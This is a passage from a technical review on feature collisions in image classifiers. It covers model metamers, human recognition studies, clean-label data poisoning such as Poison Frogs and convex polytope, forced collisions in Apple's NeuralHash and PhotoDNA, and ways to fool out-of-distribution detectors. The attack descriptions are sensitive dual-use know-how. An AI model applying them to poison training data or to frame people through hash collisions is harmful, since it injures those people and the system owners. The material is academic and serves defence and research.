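They tested ResNet-50 and DeiT-S, a small vision transformer, each in an ordinary and an adversarially trained version, on about 1,000 ImageNet source images with five targets each. The table gives averages. The distance from the target is the root-mean-square difference per pixel value, apparently on a scale from 0 to 1. The path is the straight line from the source to the search result, and the triangle has the source and two search results as its corners.

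| Model | Distance from target | LPIPS from target | Confidence at source | Confidence along path | Confidence over triangle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.008 | 0.002 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.56 |
| ResNet-50, adversarially trained | 0.029 | 0.057 | 0.88 | 0.93 | 0.83 |
| DeiT-S | 0.011 | 0.024 | 0.85 | 0.94 | 0.68 |
| DeiT-S, adversarially trained | 0.046 | 0.219 | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.59 |

For the ordinary ResNet-50, the result differs from the target by about 2 levels out of 255 per pixel value, so a person sees the target. The results for the adversarially trained DeiT-S contain visible traces of the source, which makes that model's response easier to defend. The adversarially trained ResNet-50 keeps its confidence over much more of the triangle than the ordinary one. This fits the claim in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, 2019)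 that training against small perturbations can make excessive invariance worse.

### What the straight paths add

The search follows a curved path, but confidence surprisingly also stayed high along the straight line from the source to the result. Balasubramanian and colleagues describe the high-confidence region as star-like, with the source at the centre and an arm extending towards every target they tried. By contrast, ResNet-50's median confidence in the target class fell almost to zero on straight lines between 1,000 ordinary targeted adversarial examples and real images of that class.

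The arms are narrow in some directions. Confidence drops rapidly if we continue the line slightly past the search result. Confidence averages 0.56 over the ordinary ResNet-50's triangles, so many blends of the three images lose the class and the region isn't convex. By contrast, blends of inputs that share first-layer activations all keep the class.

A high-confidence path is weaker evidence than it seems. In *Input Space Mode Connectivity in Deep Neural Networks*, Vrabel, Shem-Ur and colleagues (2024) studied paths between images for which GoogLeNet, an older ImageNet classifier, predicts the same class. On a straight line between two real photographs of one class, the lowest confidence along the path had a median of about 17% (converting from their reported loss). Between a real photograph and an adversarial example, the median was about 0.25%. They avoided these drops by optimising a point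 in the middle and bending the path through it, repeating this where necessary.

Vrabel and colleagues also found connecting paths in untrained networks, and conjecture that they are a general effect of high-dimensional geometry. If so, a path between a goose and an apparent terrier needn't reflect anything the network learned about either animal. The straight paths from Level Set Traversal are more unusual than paths that can bend. Comparing them with paths in untrained networks would show how much of the effect comes from training.

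### Why equal confidence is weaker than equal features

Many different sets of logits give the same confidence in a class. Confidence also saturates near 1, so it can stay almost the same even when the network responds strongly to a change in the image.

*On the Level Sets and Invariance of Neural Tuning Landscapes* (Wang and Ponce, 2022) describes the relationship in terms of level sets. A unit's level set contains all the images that give it a particular activation. The images that match a whole layer's activations are the intersection of its units' level sets.

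These sets have similar dimensions. Within one linear region, fixing a single logit for an ImageNet classifier leaves 150,527 of the 150,528 dimensions free. Fixing all 1,000 logits leaves at least 149,528, and the earlier count for VGG-16's fc6 layer was at least 146,432. The extra conditions remove less than 3% of the dimensions, but the removed dimensions may include those that distinguish a terrier from a goose. We therefore can't infer from constant confidence that any hidden layer has lost that distinction.

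Wang and Ponce also found that the level sets of single units in an adversarially trained ResNet-50 were generally not connected. Searches from random starting points reached images farther from a unit's preferred image than searches that began at the preferred image did. Their conclusion assumes that a search can explore all of any connected piece. The result is compatible with the star-like regions, because Balasubramanian and colleagues tested only lines to images that their own search had found. The high-confidence region for "goose" may have other pieces that the search never reaches.

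### Model metamers and human recognition

Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) ran the most extensive test of hidden-layer invariances in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*. In vision science, metamers are physically different stimuli that look the same to a person, such as two mixtures of light that produce the same colour. A model metamer is a synthetic input that gives nearly the same activations as a natural image at a chosen layer of a network, so it is an approximate collision. If the network's invariances match ours, people should recognise the same object in both images.

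Feather and colleagues start from random noise and run 24,000 steps of gradient descent to reduce ‖A − A′‖/‖A‖, where A and A′ are the activations for the natural image and the metamer. A ReLU unit that is inactive for the starting noise has a gradient of zero, so it doesn't contribute to the search. They therefore treat the gradient of the ReLU at the matched layer as 1 everywhere. The network still computes its activations normally.

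They kept a metamer only if the network assigned it to the same category as the original and its activations matched the original's better than chance on each of three measures. They estimated chance from one million random pairs of training examples. In networks with shortcuts, they matched activations only at layers where all the branches meet.

About 20 people took part in each experiment. They saw an image for 300 milliseconds, followed by a noise pattern, and then chose one of 16 categories such as "bear" or "bicycle". The metamers came from 400 photographs, and no participant saw more than one version of the same photograph. In an earlier laboratory version, people classified 88.8% of the natural images correctly, and the online participants did at least as well. Random guessing would be correct about 6% of the time.

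Feather and colleagues asked people to name the object instead of asking whether the two images looked the same. People can notice differences unrelated to the category, and training a network only to classify objects doesn't require it to preserve those differences. The naming test is therefore easier to pass, and a network that fails it would also fail a test of whether the images look the same.

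For all ten standard networks, recognition fell from layer to layer and was close to chance at the last ones, where many of the metamers looked like noise. The networks themselves continued to classify these images correctly. Feather and colleagues then tried several changes to training and design:

| Change | Human recognition of late-layer metamers |
|---|---|
| Much larger training sets | Still poor |
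| Training without labels | Still close to chance, with some gains at middle layers |
| Training on stylised images, to reduce reliance on texture | No improvement |
| Training with random perturbations | No benefit like that of adversarial training |
| Adversarial training | Clearly better, but below natural images |
| Filtering out fine detail before reducing resolution | Large gains at middle layers, little at the end |

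Robustness to adversarial examples doesn't by itself explain why adversarial training makes metamers more recognisable. Among 25 adversarially trained networks, Feather and colleagues found no significant correlation between robustness and the recognisability of the metamers. They also found that people recognised the metamers of one modified AlexNet much better than those of another that was equally robust.

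They found the same decline in two networks trained to recognise spoken words. *Model Metamers Reveal Invariances in Graph Neural Networks* (2025) extends the method to networks that take graphs as input.

### What other networks make of the metamers

Feather and colleagues also showed each network's metamers to the other networks. The other networks mostly failed to recognise metamers from the late layers of a standard ResNet-50. Across 219 layers of the visual networks, the metamers that other networks recognised well tended to be the ones that people recognised well.

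Comparing networks helps separate useful invariances from accidental ones. If a classifier had to ignore a difference to do its task well, other good classifiers should ignore it too. The late-layer metamers differ from the original images in ways that one network ignores and others don't, so the task can't require those invariances. Adversarial training made the metamers more recognisable to other networks as well as to people, which suggests it removes some of a network's peculiarities.

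*Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers* (Lukas, Mueller and colleagues, 2025) tested this idea by matching several networks at once. The search ran for 40,000 steps, switching between networks every ten steps. Metamers from a late layer of a single network were again unrecognisable, but matching four convolutional networks produced recognisable ones.

Part of this could come from adding conditions. An image that matches four networks must lie in all four of their colliding sets, which leaves it less room to differ from the original. But the joint metamers of four vision transformers were neither natural-looking nor recognisable. Adversarially trained transformers gave natural-looking images that still scored low on recognition. The choice of networks therefore matters as well as their number.

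Lukas and colleagues measured recognition with classifiers instead of people. The correlation Feather and colleagues found gives some support for this substitution, but it came from metamers of single networks.

### Do the results depend on the search?

Every experiment on ordinary networks examines only the colliding images that a particular search happens to find. Nanda, Majumdar and colleagues (2021), in *Do Invariances in Deep Neural Networks Align with Human Perception?*, show that the choice of loss can reverse the conclusion. They compared three versions of the search:

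- Matching the activations and nothing else, as Feather and colleagues do.
- Matching them with an added preference for smooth, natural-looking images.
- Matching them with an added reward for looking different from the target, as measured by LPIPS.

When the search only matched activations, people judged whether the result looked more like the target image or the noise the search started from. They chose the target 5.3% of the time for a standard ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, and 99.5% of the time for an adversarially trained one. When the search also favoured natural images, even the standard network's results took on some of the target's colours and patterns. When the search instead rewarded difference from the target, every network, including the adversarially trained ones, appeared to share almost no invariances with people.

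The 5.3% is far below the 50% that guessing would give, so people consistently saw the starting noise in the result. At the first layer, one reason is that plain gradient descent never changes the part of the starting image that lies in the null space. Deeper layers don't have one fixed null space, but noise that the network doesn't respond to is still likely to remain, because little in the search would remove it.

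Nanda and colleagues recommend only matching activations when comparing networks, because a preference for natural images hides differences between networks and a reward for unnatural ones makes every network fail. This is sensible, but the other two searches are also useful. A single unrecognisable collision proves that a network has an invariance people lack, and the search that rewards difference is the best way to look for one. None of the three searches measures what share of the colliding set a person would recognise, because none samples the set evenly.

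Feather and colleagues accept that uneven sampling could distort comparisons between networks, but argue that it can't explain why unrecognisable metamers exist at all. They also checked whether poor matching was to blame, but the closeness of the match didn't predict how well people recognised the image. Changing the search procedure altered how the metamers looked, but people still recognised them poorly.

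Feather and colleagues also tried adding a preference for smooth images when making metamers for AlexNet. Recognition improved, but less than with adversarial training, and the activations tended to match less well. Their main searches only matched activations, and the late-layer results looked like noise. A preference for natural images therefore seems to explain at least part of why code inversions resemble the target's class. Li and colleagues conjecture instead that the resemblance arises because the search stops at the edge of the colliding set.

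### Do unnatural images matter?

Feather and colleagues found that modest changes to training and architecture brought the networks closer to people, so they argue that the mismatch isn't inevitable. They agree that disagreement on unfamiliar images is unsurprising, because a network trained on photographs has learned nothing about how to treat noise-like images, and many different functions fit the same photographs. One could also reasonably object that such images never occur in ordinary use.

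That reply shows that we can reduce these invariances, but not that they affect performance on photographs. Feather and colleagues' results suggest that the connection is weak. They compared how recognisable models' metamers were with the models' accuracy on distorted photographs, line drawings and other unfamiliar images, and found no significant correlation on either of two benchmarks. The shiftMNIST experiment is better evidence that such invariances cause practical problems, because a network that had ignored the shape of the digits failed when one pixel was removed, and finding this failure didn't require a search for unusual images.

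People might also have peculiar invariances. We can't make metamers for a person the way we can for a network, because we can't read or control the activity of a whole brain. *MAME* describes a search that uses feedback from human observers instead. Feather and colleagues were able to reduce the invariances peculiar to individual networks, and they argue from this that recognition doesn't require such invariances. But this doesn't show that people have none.

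Passing the metamer test alone would prove little. A network that copied its input unchanged would recognise nothing, yet it would pass perfectly, because its only metamer for an image would be the image itself. Feather and colleagues suggest that the brain may also retain more information than it appears to. It could represent an object's identity and pose separately, so that we can name the object from any angle while still knowing the angle. Such a system would have useful invariances in its answers even though few inputs collided in its features.

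## What can an attacker do with colliding inputs?

An attacker can use colliding inputs against any system that treats closeness in feature space as evidence that two inputs are alike. Such systems include classifiers trained on fixed features, image-matching systems that compare short codes computed from features, detectors that flag unfamiliar inputs, and the learned similarity measures that null-space changes can mislead. Collisions are less useful to an attacker who only wants a trained classifier to mislabel an image they can alter, because a small adversarial perturbation usually does that without matching a whole layer's activations.

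### Poisoning with correctly labelled images

The poison images in *Poison Frogs!*, described in the first section, look like a base class but have nearly the same features as a target image from another class. When the victim retrains the classifier on these images, it learns to assign their features to the base class. It then tends to misclassify the target as the base class too, without the attacker having to alter the target.

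Suppose the victim retrains only the last layer, which, with two classes, divides feature space along a flat boundary. If the poison ends up on the base side at a distance m from the boundary, every image whose features lie within m of the poison's is on that side too. An approximate collision is therefore enough, and an exact one always works once the classifier has learned the poison's label.

Shafahi and colleagues tested both kinds of retraining. Their attacker knows the network and its weights but not the training data, which is realistic when the victim starts from a public pretrained network.

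| | Last layer only | Whole network |
|---|---|---|
| Network and data | InceptionV3, ImageNet dogs and fish | Small AlexNet, CIFAR-10 |
| Poisons | 1 | 50, each with a faint copy of the target |
| Success | 100% of 1,099 targets | About 60% for birds and dogs, 53% for aeroplanes and frogs |
| Effect of retraining | The boundary turns by 23 degrees on average | The boundary barely moves, but the target's features do |

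In the last-layer experiment, accuracy on other images fell by an average of 0.2 percentage points from 99.5%, so the owner would probably not notice. The attack also succeeded every time even when no pixel value could change by more than 2 levels out of 255. But Shafahi and colleagues warn against expecting a 100% success rate in general. Their last layer had 2,048 trainable weights and was trained on only 1,801 images, so it could fit every label, including the poison's. With more images per weight, the trained network might misclassify the poison and still classify the target correctly.

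Retraining the whole network is harder to exploit because a collision depends on the weights, and training changes them. A single poison failed because the early layers adjusted until its features returned to the base class, while the target's stayed where they were. Shafahi and colleagues then made 50 poisons from different base images and blended the target into each at up to 30% opacity. Training could not separate all of these from the target and instead moved the target into the base class.

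The 60% figure comes from 30 trials, so its standard error is about 9 percentage points. The network was also weak, with a test accuracy of 74.5%. Attacks on the 50 aeroplanes that the network classified least confidently succeeded 70% of the time. Leaving out the feature matching, the variety of base images or the blended target made the attack unreliable. The blending also makes the result weaker evidence about collisions, because the poisons contain a visible trace of the target that the network can reasonably learn from.

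The attacker also needs a way to get images into the training set. *SAGE* (2026), a proposal for cleaning poisoned data, cites earlier work showing that someone could have controlled 0.01% of a web-scale dataset such as LAION-400M by buying expired domains that the dataset indexed. That would be about 40,000 images.

### Later poisoning attacks and defences

*Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets* (Zhu, 2019) removed the need to know the victim's network with an attack called convex polytope, in which several poisons surround the target in feature space. If the target's features are a weighted average of the poisons' features, a linear last layer gives the target the same weighted average of their scores. Once training puts all the poisons on the base side of the boundary, the target must be there too, even though none of them collides with it.

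The survey *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (2025) reports that this attack succeeded half the time with 1% of the training data poisoned, far more often than plain feature collision did when the attacker couldn't inspect the network. It also reports that feature-collision poisons gradually lose their effect if the victim later retrains on clean data.

*MetaPoison* (2020) does not use collisions. Its poisons work even when the victim trains from random starting weights, which leaves no fixed features to match. The method estimates how the poisons will affect training and adjusts them accordingly. Gradient matching, another later attack, chooses poisons that push the weights in the direction the attacker wants. Removing collisions from a network would therefore not protect it from clean-label poisoning.

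Collision-based poisons are vulnerable to detection because their features lie among images of one class while they are labelled as another. Some defences look for this mismatch by comparing each training image's label with those of its nearest neighbours in feature space. *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025) cites very high detection rates for the clean-label defences it covers against the classical feature-collision and convex-polytope attacks. The label comparison can fail if poisons outnumber the genuine images around the target. Feature collision remains a standard test for defences, and *SAGE* uses it as one of three representative attacks.

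### What a hash adds to a feature collision

A perceptual hash is a short code that should be the same or nearly the same for images that look alike. Platforms use these hashes to find copies of known illegal images without storing the images. In 2021, Apple announced NeuralHash, a learned version for detecting child sexual abuse material on users' devices. Apple withdrew the plan after criticism, but the software remains on its devices.

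*Learning to Break Deep Perceptual Hashing* (Struppek, Hintersdorf and colleagues, 2021) describes how Apple's NeuralHash computes an image's hash. A neural network turns a 360 × 360 colour image into 128 features, and a fixed matrix turns those into 96 numbers. The hash records only whether each number is positive, which gives 96 bits.

Images with identical features always have the same hash, but images with the same hash can have quite different features. A ReLU layer discards the size of negative pre-activations, and a hash also discards the size of positive ones. In the three-unit layer from earlier sections, the inputs that share activations with (2, −1) form the segment from (2, 0) to (2, −2). If we keep only the signs, the segment becomes an infinite wedge of all inputs with x₁ > 0 and x₂ between −x₁ and 0.

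This makes an exact match much easier to reach. Rounding the pixels can break an exact match between 128 real-valued features, but hash bits stay the same under small errors as long as none of the 96 numbers is too close to zero. A match also has more serious consequences than a shared class, because the system treats it as evidence that two files show the same picture.

### Forced collisions in NeuralHash

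Struppek and colleagues extracted the network from a Mac and used gradient descent to alter 10,000 ImageNet photographs so that their hashes would match hashes on a list. They used the hashes of 20,580 dog photographs in place of the list of illegal images. The match was exact for 90.81% of the altered photographs. The average change was equivalent to about 4 levels out of 255 per colour value, and most of the altered images had patches of colour that were often hard to notice.

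The experiment paired each photograph with the closest hash on the list, which made the task easier. If hash bits were independent coin tosses, the closest of 20,580 hashes would differ from the photograph's own hash in about 29 of the 96 bits, compared with about 48 for a hash chosen at random. The success rate therefore doesn't apply to an attacker who needs to match one particular hash.

The altered photograph still looks like the original, so the attack depends on small changes flipping many bits. Like the matched logits of ResNet-152, this result doesn't show that the network is insensitive to the visible differences between ordinary photographs and photographs of dogs.

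This attack requires both a hash from the list and access to the network, which anyone with the device can extract. Apple encrypted the list, but Struppek and colleagues point out that an attacker could collect illegal images and compute hashes that are likely to be on it. The attacker could then send altered images to other people to frame them or to flood the reviewers with false alarms.

Educated Guesswork, a technology blog, argued after the first published collision that the result was unsurprising and changed little. Apple's system had safeguards beyond the hash. According to its engineers, it would flag an account only after about 30 matches, and staff would then review the images. The threshold protects well against accidental matches, but someone who can make one collision can make 30. Human review and a second hash kept secret on the server protect better against deliberate matches.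 Struppek and colleagues note that a second hash would require the provider to access the unencrypted images, which undermines the privacy case for the system.

### Attacks without access to the network

*Exploiting and Defending Against the Approximate Linearity of Apple's NeuralHash* (2022) found that the hash is approximately linear in its inputs, which helps an attacker predict how changing an input will affect its hash without seeing the weights. In *LLM-Guided Program Evolution for Targeted Black-Box Attacks on Perceptual Hash Algorithms* (2026), Krylov, Rakhov and colleagues used a language model to improve attack programs that only submit images and read their hashes. They tested the programs on NeuralHash and three other hashes, and counted a near-match as a success. The programs matched or beat earlier black-box attacks with substantially fewer queries, but the test used only 30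 pairs of images.

Some collisions occur between unaltered images. In *Breaking Widely Deployed Perceptual Hash Functions*, Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel (2026) hashed 202,599 photographs of celebrities' faces and found 12 exact NeuralHash collisions between clearly different pictures. The first appeared after about 70,000 hashes, whereas an ideal 96-bit hash would need about 280 trillion. The same number of non-human images produced none. Apple reproduced the results.

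For faces, many of the hash's bits favour one value, and many pairs of bits tend to agree or disagree. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel estimate that the hash therefore resists collisions, meaning any two faces that match, only as well as an ideal hash of about 31 bits. Under the same model, matching the hash of a particular face would take more than a billion other faces, though proportionally fewer if any hash on a long list would do. The collection consists mostly of frontal celebrity portraits, so the collision rate could be quite different for other photographs, including those the system was meant to detect.

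Replacing the neural network wouldn't necessarily solve the problem. Microsoft's widely used PhotoDNA relies on traditional image processing, but Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel found 32 pairs of different faces that would count as matches under one threshold from earlier research. *White-Box Attacks on PhotoDNA Perceptual Hash Function* (Deryck, Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel, 2026) studies attacks based on PhotoDNA's internal workings. CyberInsider reports that Microsoft confirmed at least some of these attacks affect the deployed version.

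Recent defences offer guarantees against different attacks. *Double Down on Defense* (2026) protects an existing learned hash without retraining it, and guarantees that no change below a certain size lets a listed image escape detection. This guarantee doesn't rule out matches with completely different images. In *CertPHash*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025) train a new hash, aiming to guarantee protection against both evasion and collision. Any guarantee against collisions must be limited to certain images or sizes of change, because there are far more possible images than hashes.

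### Detectors of unfamiliar inputs

An out-of-distribution detector is meant to flag inputs unlike a network's training data. Many detectors compute a score from the network's features or logits. Li and colleagues' observation about later layers also applies to these detectors. If two inputs have identical activations at a layer, any fixed score computed from that layer onwards is the same for both. An attacker who makes a strange image collide with an ordinary one therefore gets the ordinary image's score.

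The features needn't match exactly. Suppose the detector's score is the distance from an input's features to those of the nearest training image. If the strange image's features lie within δ of the ordinary image's, its score can be at most δ higher. The attack works if this increase doesn't push the score past the alarm threshold. The attacker needs an ordinary image that the detector accepts and a way to find a collision, such as access to the network's weights.

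A detector that reads only the matched features would even give Feather and colleagues' noise-like metamers nearly the same scores as the original photographs.

A detector that also reads the pixels, or a layer before the collision, may be able to separate the pair, but only if it responds to the difference between them. A check for fine-grained noise might catch a noisy metamer but miss a smoother collision, and an attacker who knows about the check can search for a colliding image that also passes it.

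Feature-based detectors can also miss unfamiliar inputs without an attack. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) argues that a better distance measure cannot remove some of their errors, because the learned features may not distinguish familiar inputs from unfamiliar ones. *Domain Feature Collapse* (2025) gives a reason this can happen. A network trained on a single domain, such as one type of medical image, doesn't have to recognise that domain to do its task, so its features may carry no information about it. The paper claims to prove that this loss is inevitable. But trained networks can keep information their task doesn't require, as Jacobsen and colleagues' invertible network did, so the extent of the loss has to be measured in each case.

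Feature-based detectors often work well on standard tests. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) reports that several of them reliably separated CIFAR-10 images from various unfamiliar images, although their scores were much less useful for telling kinds of unfamiliar images apart. Good results on such a test can't rule out collisions, because an attacker can search for rare inputs that the test set doesn't contain.

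## Can collisions be removed, and at what cost?

Designers can remove exact collisions from a network's hidden layers, but not from its class scores, because there are far fewer scores than pixels. A remedy can still change where collisions occur, which inputs collide and how hard the collisions are to find. Most proposed remedies either turn exact collisions into approximate ones or have no published tests on classifiers.

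### Other activation functions

Leaky ReLU multiplies a negative pre-activation by a small slope, often 0.01, instead of replacing it with zero. With that slope, pre-activations of −1 and −2 become −0.01 and −0.02, so they no longer collide exactly, but the gap between them is 100 times smaller than before the activation. In the three-unit layer from earlier sections, the inputs (2, −1) and (2, −2) now give (2, −0.01, −0.01) and (2, −0.02, 0). The inputs are 1 apart, but their activations are only 0.014 apart.

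Puthawala and colleagues point out that a leaky ReLU layer is injective whenever W has rank d, but may be unstable if the slope is close to zero. If a is the slope and σ is the smallest factor by which W stretches any vector, we can guarantee only that

‖y − y′‖ ≥ aσ‖x − x′‖.

With a = 0.01 and σ = 1, three such layers guarantee only that two inputs stay at least one millionth of their original distance apart. The guarantee is much stronger, and doesn't depend on a, if each layer would be injective with ordinary ReLU. A later layer could multiply the small difference by 100, but training doesn't encourage this unless the difference helps predict the label. If a layer has fewer units than inputs, its null space causes exact collisions with any activation function.

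Activation functions that flatten out gradually have a similar problem. Li and colleagues note that their observations hold approximately for the sigmoid, tanh and ELU. The table shows the gap between a unit's outputs for three pairs of pre-activations.

| Activation function | −1 and −2 | −5 and −10 | 5 and 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Leaky ReLU, slope 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 5 |
| ELU | 0.23 | 0.007 | 5 |
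| Sigmoid | 0.15 | 0.007 | 0.007 |
| Tanh | 0.20 | 0.00009 | 0.00009 |
| GELU | 0.11 | 0.000001 | 5 |

ELU, the sigmoid and tanh separate moderately negative values better than leaky ReLU does, but the differences between their outputs shrink towards zero as the inputs become more negative. The sigmoid and tanh also flatten for large positive values, where ReLU preserves every difference. In single precision, tanh rounds to exactly 1 for pre-activations above about 9, so exact collisions return.

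GELU, a smooth alternative to ReLU that is common in transformers, multiplies the pre-activation z by the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. As z decreases from 0, GELU falls to about −0.17 near z = −0.75 and then rises back towards zero, so it takes every value between −0.17 and 0 twice. For example, pre-activations of −0.5 and about −1.05 both give −0.154.

GELU can therefore cause exact collisions without a flat section, but far fewer of them. In a square layer with an invertible W, if k units are inactive for a ReLU target, a k-dimensional set of inputs collides with it. With GELU, each negative pre-activation has only one other value that gives the same output (or none at GELU's minimum), so k such units give at most 2ᵏ colliding inputs, counting the target. In a wider layer, most combinations of these alternative values lie outside the range of W, so no input produces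 them.

*Analysis of Invariance and Robustness via Invertibility of ReLU-Networks* describes ELU and leaky ReLU as exchanging invariance for robustness. With either function, a layer responds to input changes that ReLU would hide, but so weakly that a small error in the activations could mask the response.

### Injective layers

A layer can keep ReLU and still avoid collisions if it has enough units, for example arranged in the opposite pairs described earlier. Concatenated ReLU builds these pairs automatically by returning both max(z, 0) and max(−z, 0). Leaky ReLU combines the same pair into one output, max(z, 0) − a·max(−z, 0), where the small weight a shrinks the second term.

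Widening the first layer of the MNIST network to the minimum of 1,568 units would increase its number of weights from 200,704 to 1,229,312. Half of the weights in the wider layer could be copies of the other half with the sign reversed.

Puthawala and colleagues prove that injective ReLU networks can still approximate any Lipschitz map if the output has at least 2d + 1 dimensions. In preliminary experiments, they found that injectivity made it easier to recover the inputs of image generators. Unlike these generators, which expand a short code into a large image, a classifier has to reduce a large image to a few scores.

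Jacobsen and colleagues' invertible network avoids collisions until its last step, where it discards most of its final numbers. This is still useful, because a detector can read the discarded numbers and a different training loss can move class information out of them. However, every layer has to carry as many numbers as the image has pixel values. *Analysis of Invariance and Robustness via Invertibility of ReLU-Networks* also reports that the inverse of such a network can be very unstable, so large changes to an image may barely alter the features even before the last step.

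### Keeping distances from shrinking

Some researchers who build detectors of unfamiliar inputs try to rule out approximate collisions as well. They speak of feature collapse when a network gives unfamiliar inputs the same features as familiar ones. *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* (2021) describes the usual remedy, a bi-Lipschitz constraint, which in Euclidean distance is

K_L‖x − x′‖ ≤ ‖F(x) − F(x′)‖ ≤ K_U‖x − x′‖.

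The lower bound keeps different inputs apart, and the upper bound limits sensitivity to small changes.

A residual block, which adds its input to its output, can satisfy both bounds. Suppose the block computes x + g(x), where g stretches distances by a factor of at most L, and L is less than 1. If two inputs are a distance r apart, g can cancel at most Lr of their difference, so at least (1 − L)r remains. Designers limit L by spectral normalisation, which rescales each weight matrix according to the most it can stretch any vector. The guarantee weakens with depth. If L is 0.9, ten blocks are guaranteed to preserve only 10⁻¹⁰ of the original distance.

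Working detectors often lack even this guarantee. *Can convolutional ResNets approximately preserve input distances?* (2021) reports that most methods perform better when they allow L to exceed 1, and shows that a network with downsampling layers can't be bi-Lipschitz. It also proves that, under fairly mild conditions, residual blocks preserve the distances between blurred versions of their inputs, a weaker result that may explain why the methods still help. *A provable control of sensitivity of neural networks through a direct parameterization* (2024) proposes a network whose design sets the two bounds directly.

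The experiments are encouraging but limited. On a toy dataset, *On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty* (2021) found that a model with residual connections and spectral normalisation was uncertain far from its training data, where a simple feed-forward model was confident. *Training, Architecture, and Prior for Deterministic Uncertainty Methods* (2023) compared two remedies on datasets including MNIST and CIFAR-100. Bi-Lipschitz constraints reduced feature collapse, mostly because of the residual connections. Training the network to also reconstruct its input did not prevent some features from collapsing completely.

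The same work also found that when the design made a network trained on MNIST encode colour, the network performed worse on coloured digits. A digit classifier should ignore colour, but a constraint that preserves every difference can preserve misleading ones. *On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty* (2021) adds that the constraint depends on a measure of distance, which is hard to choose for high-dimensional data. In Euclidean distance, the 20-pixel change that turns a 3 into a 5 may be smaller than a shift that leaves the digit the same.

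### Penalties during training

Li and colleagues suggest a penalty that discourages nearly parallel weight rows. They don't test it, but a layer with two inputs, two units and zero biases shows why it might help. If the angle between the rows is θ, both units are off in a wedge of 180° − θ, and all inputs in the wedge collide. The wedge covers almost half the plane when the rows are nearly parallel and a quarter of it when they are perpendicular.

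*Analysis of Invariance and Robustness via Invertibility of ReLU-Networks* describes how nearly parallel rows can also cause approximate collisions when ReLU switches off a third unit. Suppose we add the row (0, 1) to the earlier layer with rows (1, 0) and (1, 0.01). The layer responds fully to changes in x₂ while the third unit is active, but barely responds when it is off. Spreading out the first two rows would reduce this problem. The same change to the MNIST network's first layer wouldn't remove its 528 null-space dimensions, because 256 rows can't span 784 dimensions.

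Ozbulak and colleagues propose reducing the null space through pruning, spectral normalisation or weight decay, and expect compact networks to have fewer collisions. They leave all of this to future work, and there are reasons to doubt it would help. Pruning a whole unit removes a row from W, which can enlarge the null space but never shrink it. Spectral normalisation divides the matrix by a single number, which leaves the null space unchanged. Weight decay pulls weights towards zero and may weaken directions that already have little effect. Ozbulak and colleagues also recommend distillation, which trains a small network to imitate a larger one, but it is unclear why this would remove the larger network's invariances.

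Zhang, Nord and Chen (2022), in *Learning Representation for Bayesian Optimization with Collision-free Regularization*, did test a collision penalty, though not on a classifier. Bayesian optimisation looks for the input that maximises a function that is expensive to evaluate. In their method, a neural network computes features of each input, and a statistical model predicts the function from those features. If inputs xᵢ and xⱼ have measured values vᵢ and vⱼ, the pair adds a penalty of

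max(λ|vᵢ − vⱼ| − ‖F(xᵢ) − F(xⱼ)‖, 0).

With λ = 1, two inputs whose values differ by 3 and whose features are 1 apart add a penalty of 2. Inputs with equal values add no penalty, so the network can still discard differences that don't affect the value.

Zhang and colleagues report that the penalty improved optimisation on several synthetic and real tasks. In one example, training error was about the same with and without the penalty, but features collided more without it, so low training error doesn't show that collisions are rare. They also found that making the network more complex often didn't reduce collisions.

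We could adapt the penalty to classifiers by replacing |vᵢ − vⱼ| with 1 for images of different classes and 0 for images of the same class. But the penalty would act only on pairs of training images, while the searches described earlier find colliding images outside the training set. To test the penalty properly, we would have to repeat those searches on the retrained network.

### The trade-off between invariance and sensitivity

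Adversarial training teaches a network to keep its prediction under any change of up to a distance ε. This reduces ordinary adversarial examples but can create invariance-based ones. For a given image, let ε\* be the size of the smallest change that alters its true class. If ε is larger than ε\*, the network learns to keep its prediction even when the true class has changed. If ε is smaller, a change larger than ε may still alter the prediction when the true class stays the same.

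No choice of ε avoids both problems unless the distance is always smaller between images of the same class than between images of different classes. Tramèr and colleagues prove that finding such a distance is as hard as solving the classification task, because we could then label any image by its nearest labelled example. Euclidean distance does not meet this condition. In one of their ImageNet examples, replacing a goldfinch with a pineapple changes the photograph by the same Euclidean distance as adding random noise that is hard to see.

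The main experiment used MNIST, with pixel values from 0 to 1. A program found the training image of another class that was closest to a test image after small rotations and shifts. It then made the test image more like that training image, either by changing a few pixels by any amount or by changing every pixel by up to 0.3 or 0.4. One author also edited 50 images by hand.

Forty people labelled the altered digits, mixed with unmodified ones. An attack succeeded if at least 70% of the labels agreed on a new class. Tramèr and colleagues then checked how often several classifiers agreed with people on images whose human label had changed:

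| Allowed change | Success of automated attack | Ordinary network agrees | Adversarially trained network agrees | Binary-ABS agrees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A few pixels, any amount | 55% | 80% | 56% | 47% |
| Every pixel, up to 0.3 | 21% | 33% | 0% | 0% |
| Every pixel, up to 0.4 | 37% | 51% | 16% | 8% |

Binary-ABS is another classifier designed to resist perturbations. The adversarially trained network learned to resist changes of up to 0.3 per pixel, so only the middle row tests it within that range. All three classifiers matched human labels on 99% of the unmodified digits.

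The ordinary network also made many mistakes, so robust training doesn't explain all of the disagreement. The percentages for changes of up to 0.3 are based on few images, because the automated attack rarely changed the human label. But when Tramèr and colleagues trained a series of networks with different values of ε, agreement with people fell as ε increased, and even networks trained with ε below 0.1 did worse than the ordinary network.

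The clearest case is a network mathematically guaranteed to predict the original label for 87% of test images after any change of up to 0.4 per pixel. On the 100 automatically altered images, it gave the original label 96% of the time but matched the label people chose only 63% of the time. On the hand-edited images, it matched people's labels 12% of the time. A network that never changed its answer would score about the same, since people chose a new label for 37% of the automated examples and 88% of the hand-edited ones. The guarantee is valid, but it covers changes to an image that should change the network's prediction.

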